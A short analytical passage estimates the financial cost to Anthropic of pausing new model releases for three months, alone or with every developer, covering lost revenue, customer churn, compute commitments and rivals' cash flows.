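A unilateral pause would be expensive. Suppose Anthropic released no new models for three months, and its run rate stayed at $81 billion instead of growing at its autumn pace. It would lose about $2.4 billion of revenue during the pause and end it with a run rate about $20 billion lower than otherwise. It would lose more if customers moved to a rival's newer model, which is likely when most of its sales come from models less than six months old. The pause would also use up most of a four-month lead.

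If every developer paused, none would lose customers to a rival's new release, but the pause would strain some developers' finances more than others'. Data center construction and chip deliveries would continue, so the company with the most capacity on order would gain ground. Anthropic would still owe an average of nearly $6 billion a month under its existing commitments. If the pause also stopped sales of existing models, Anthropic would have to pay that from its reserves, while Google could keep paying for chips with its search business, which brought in $63 billion in the third quarter.
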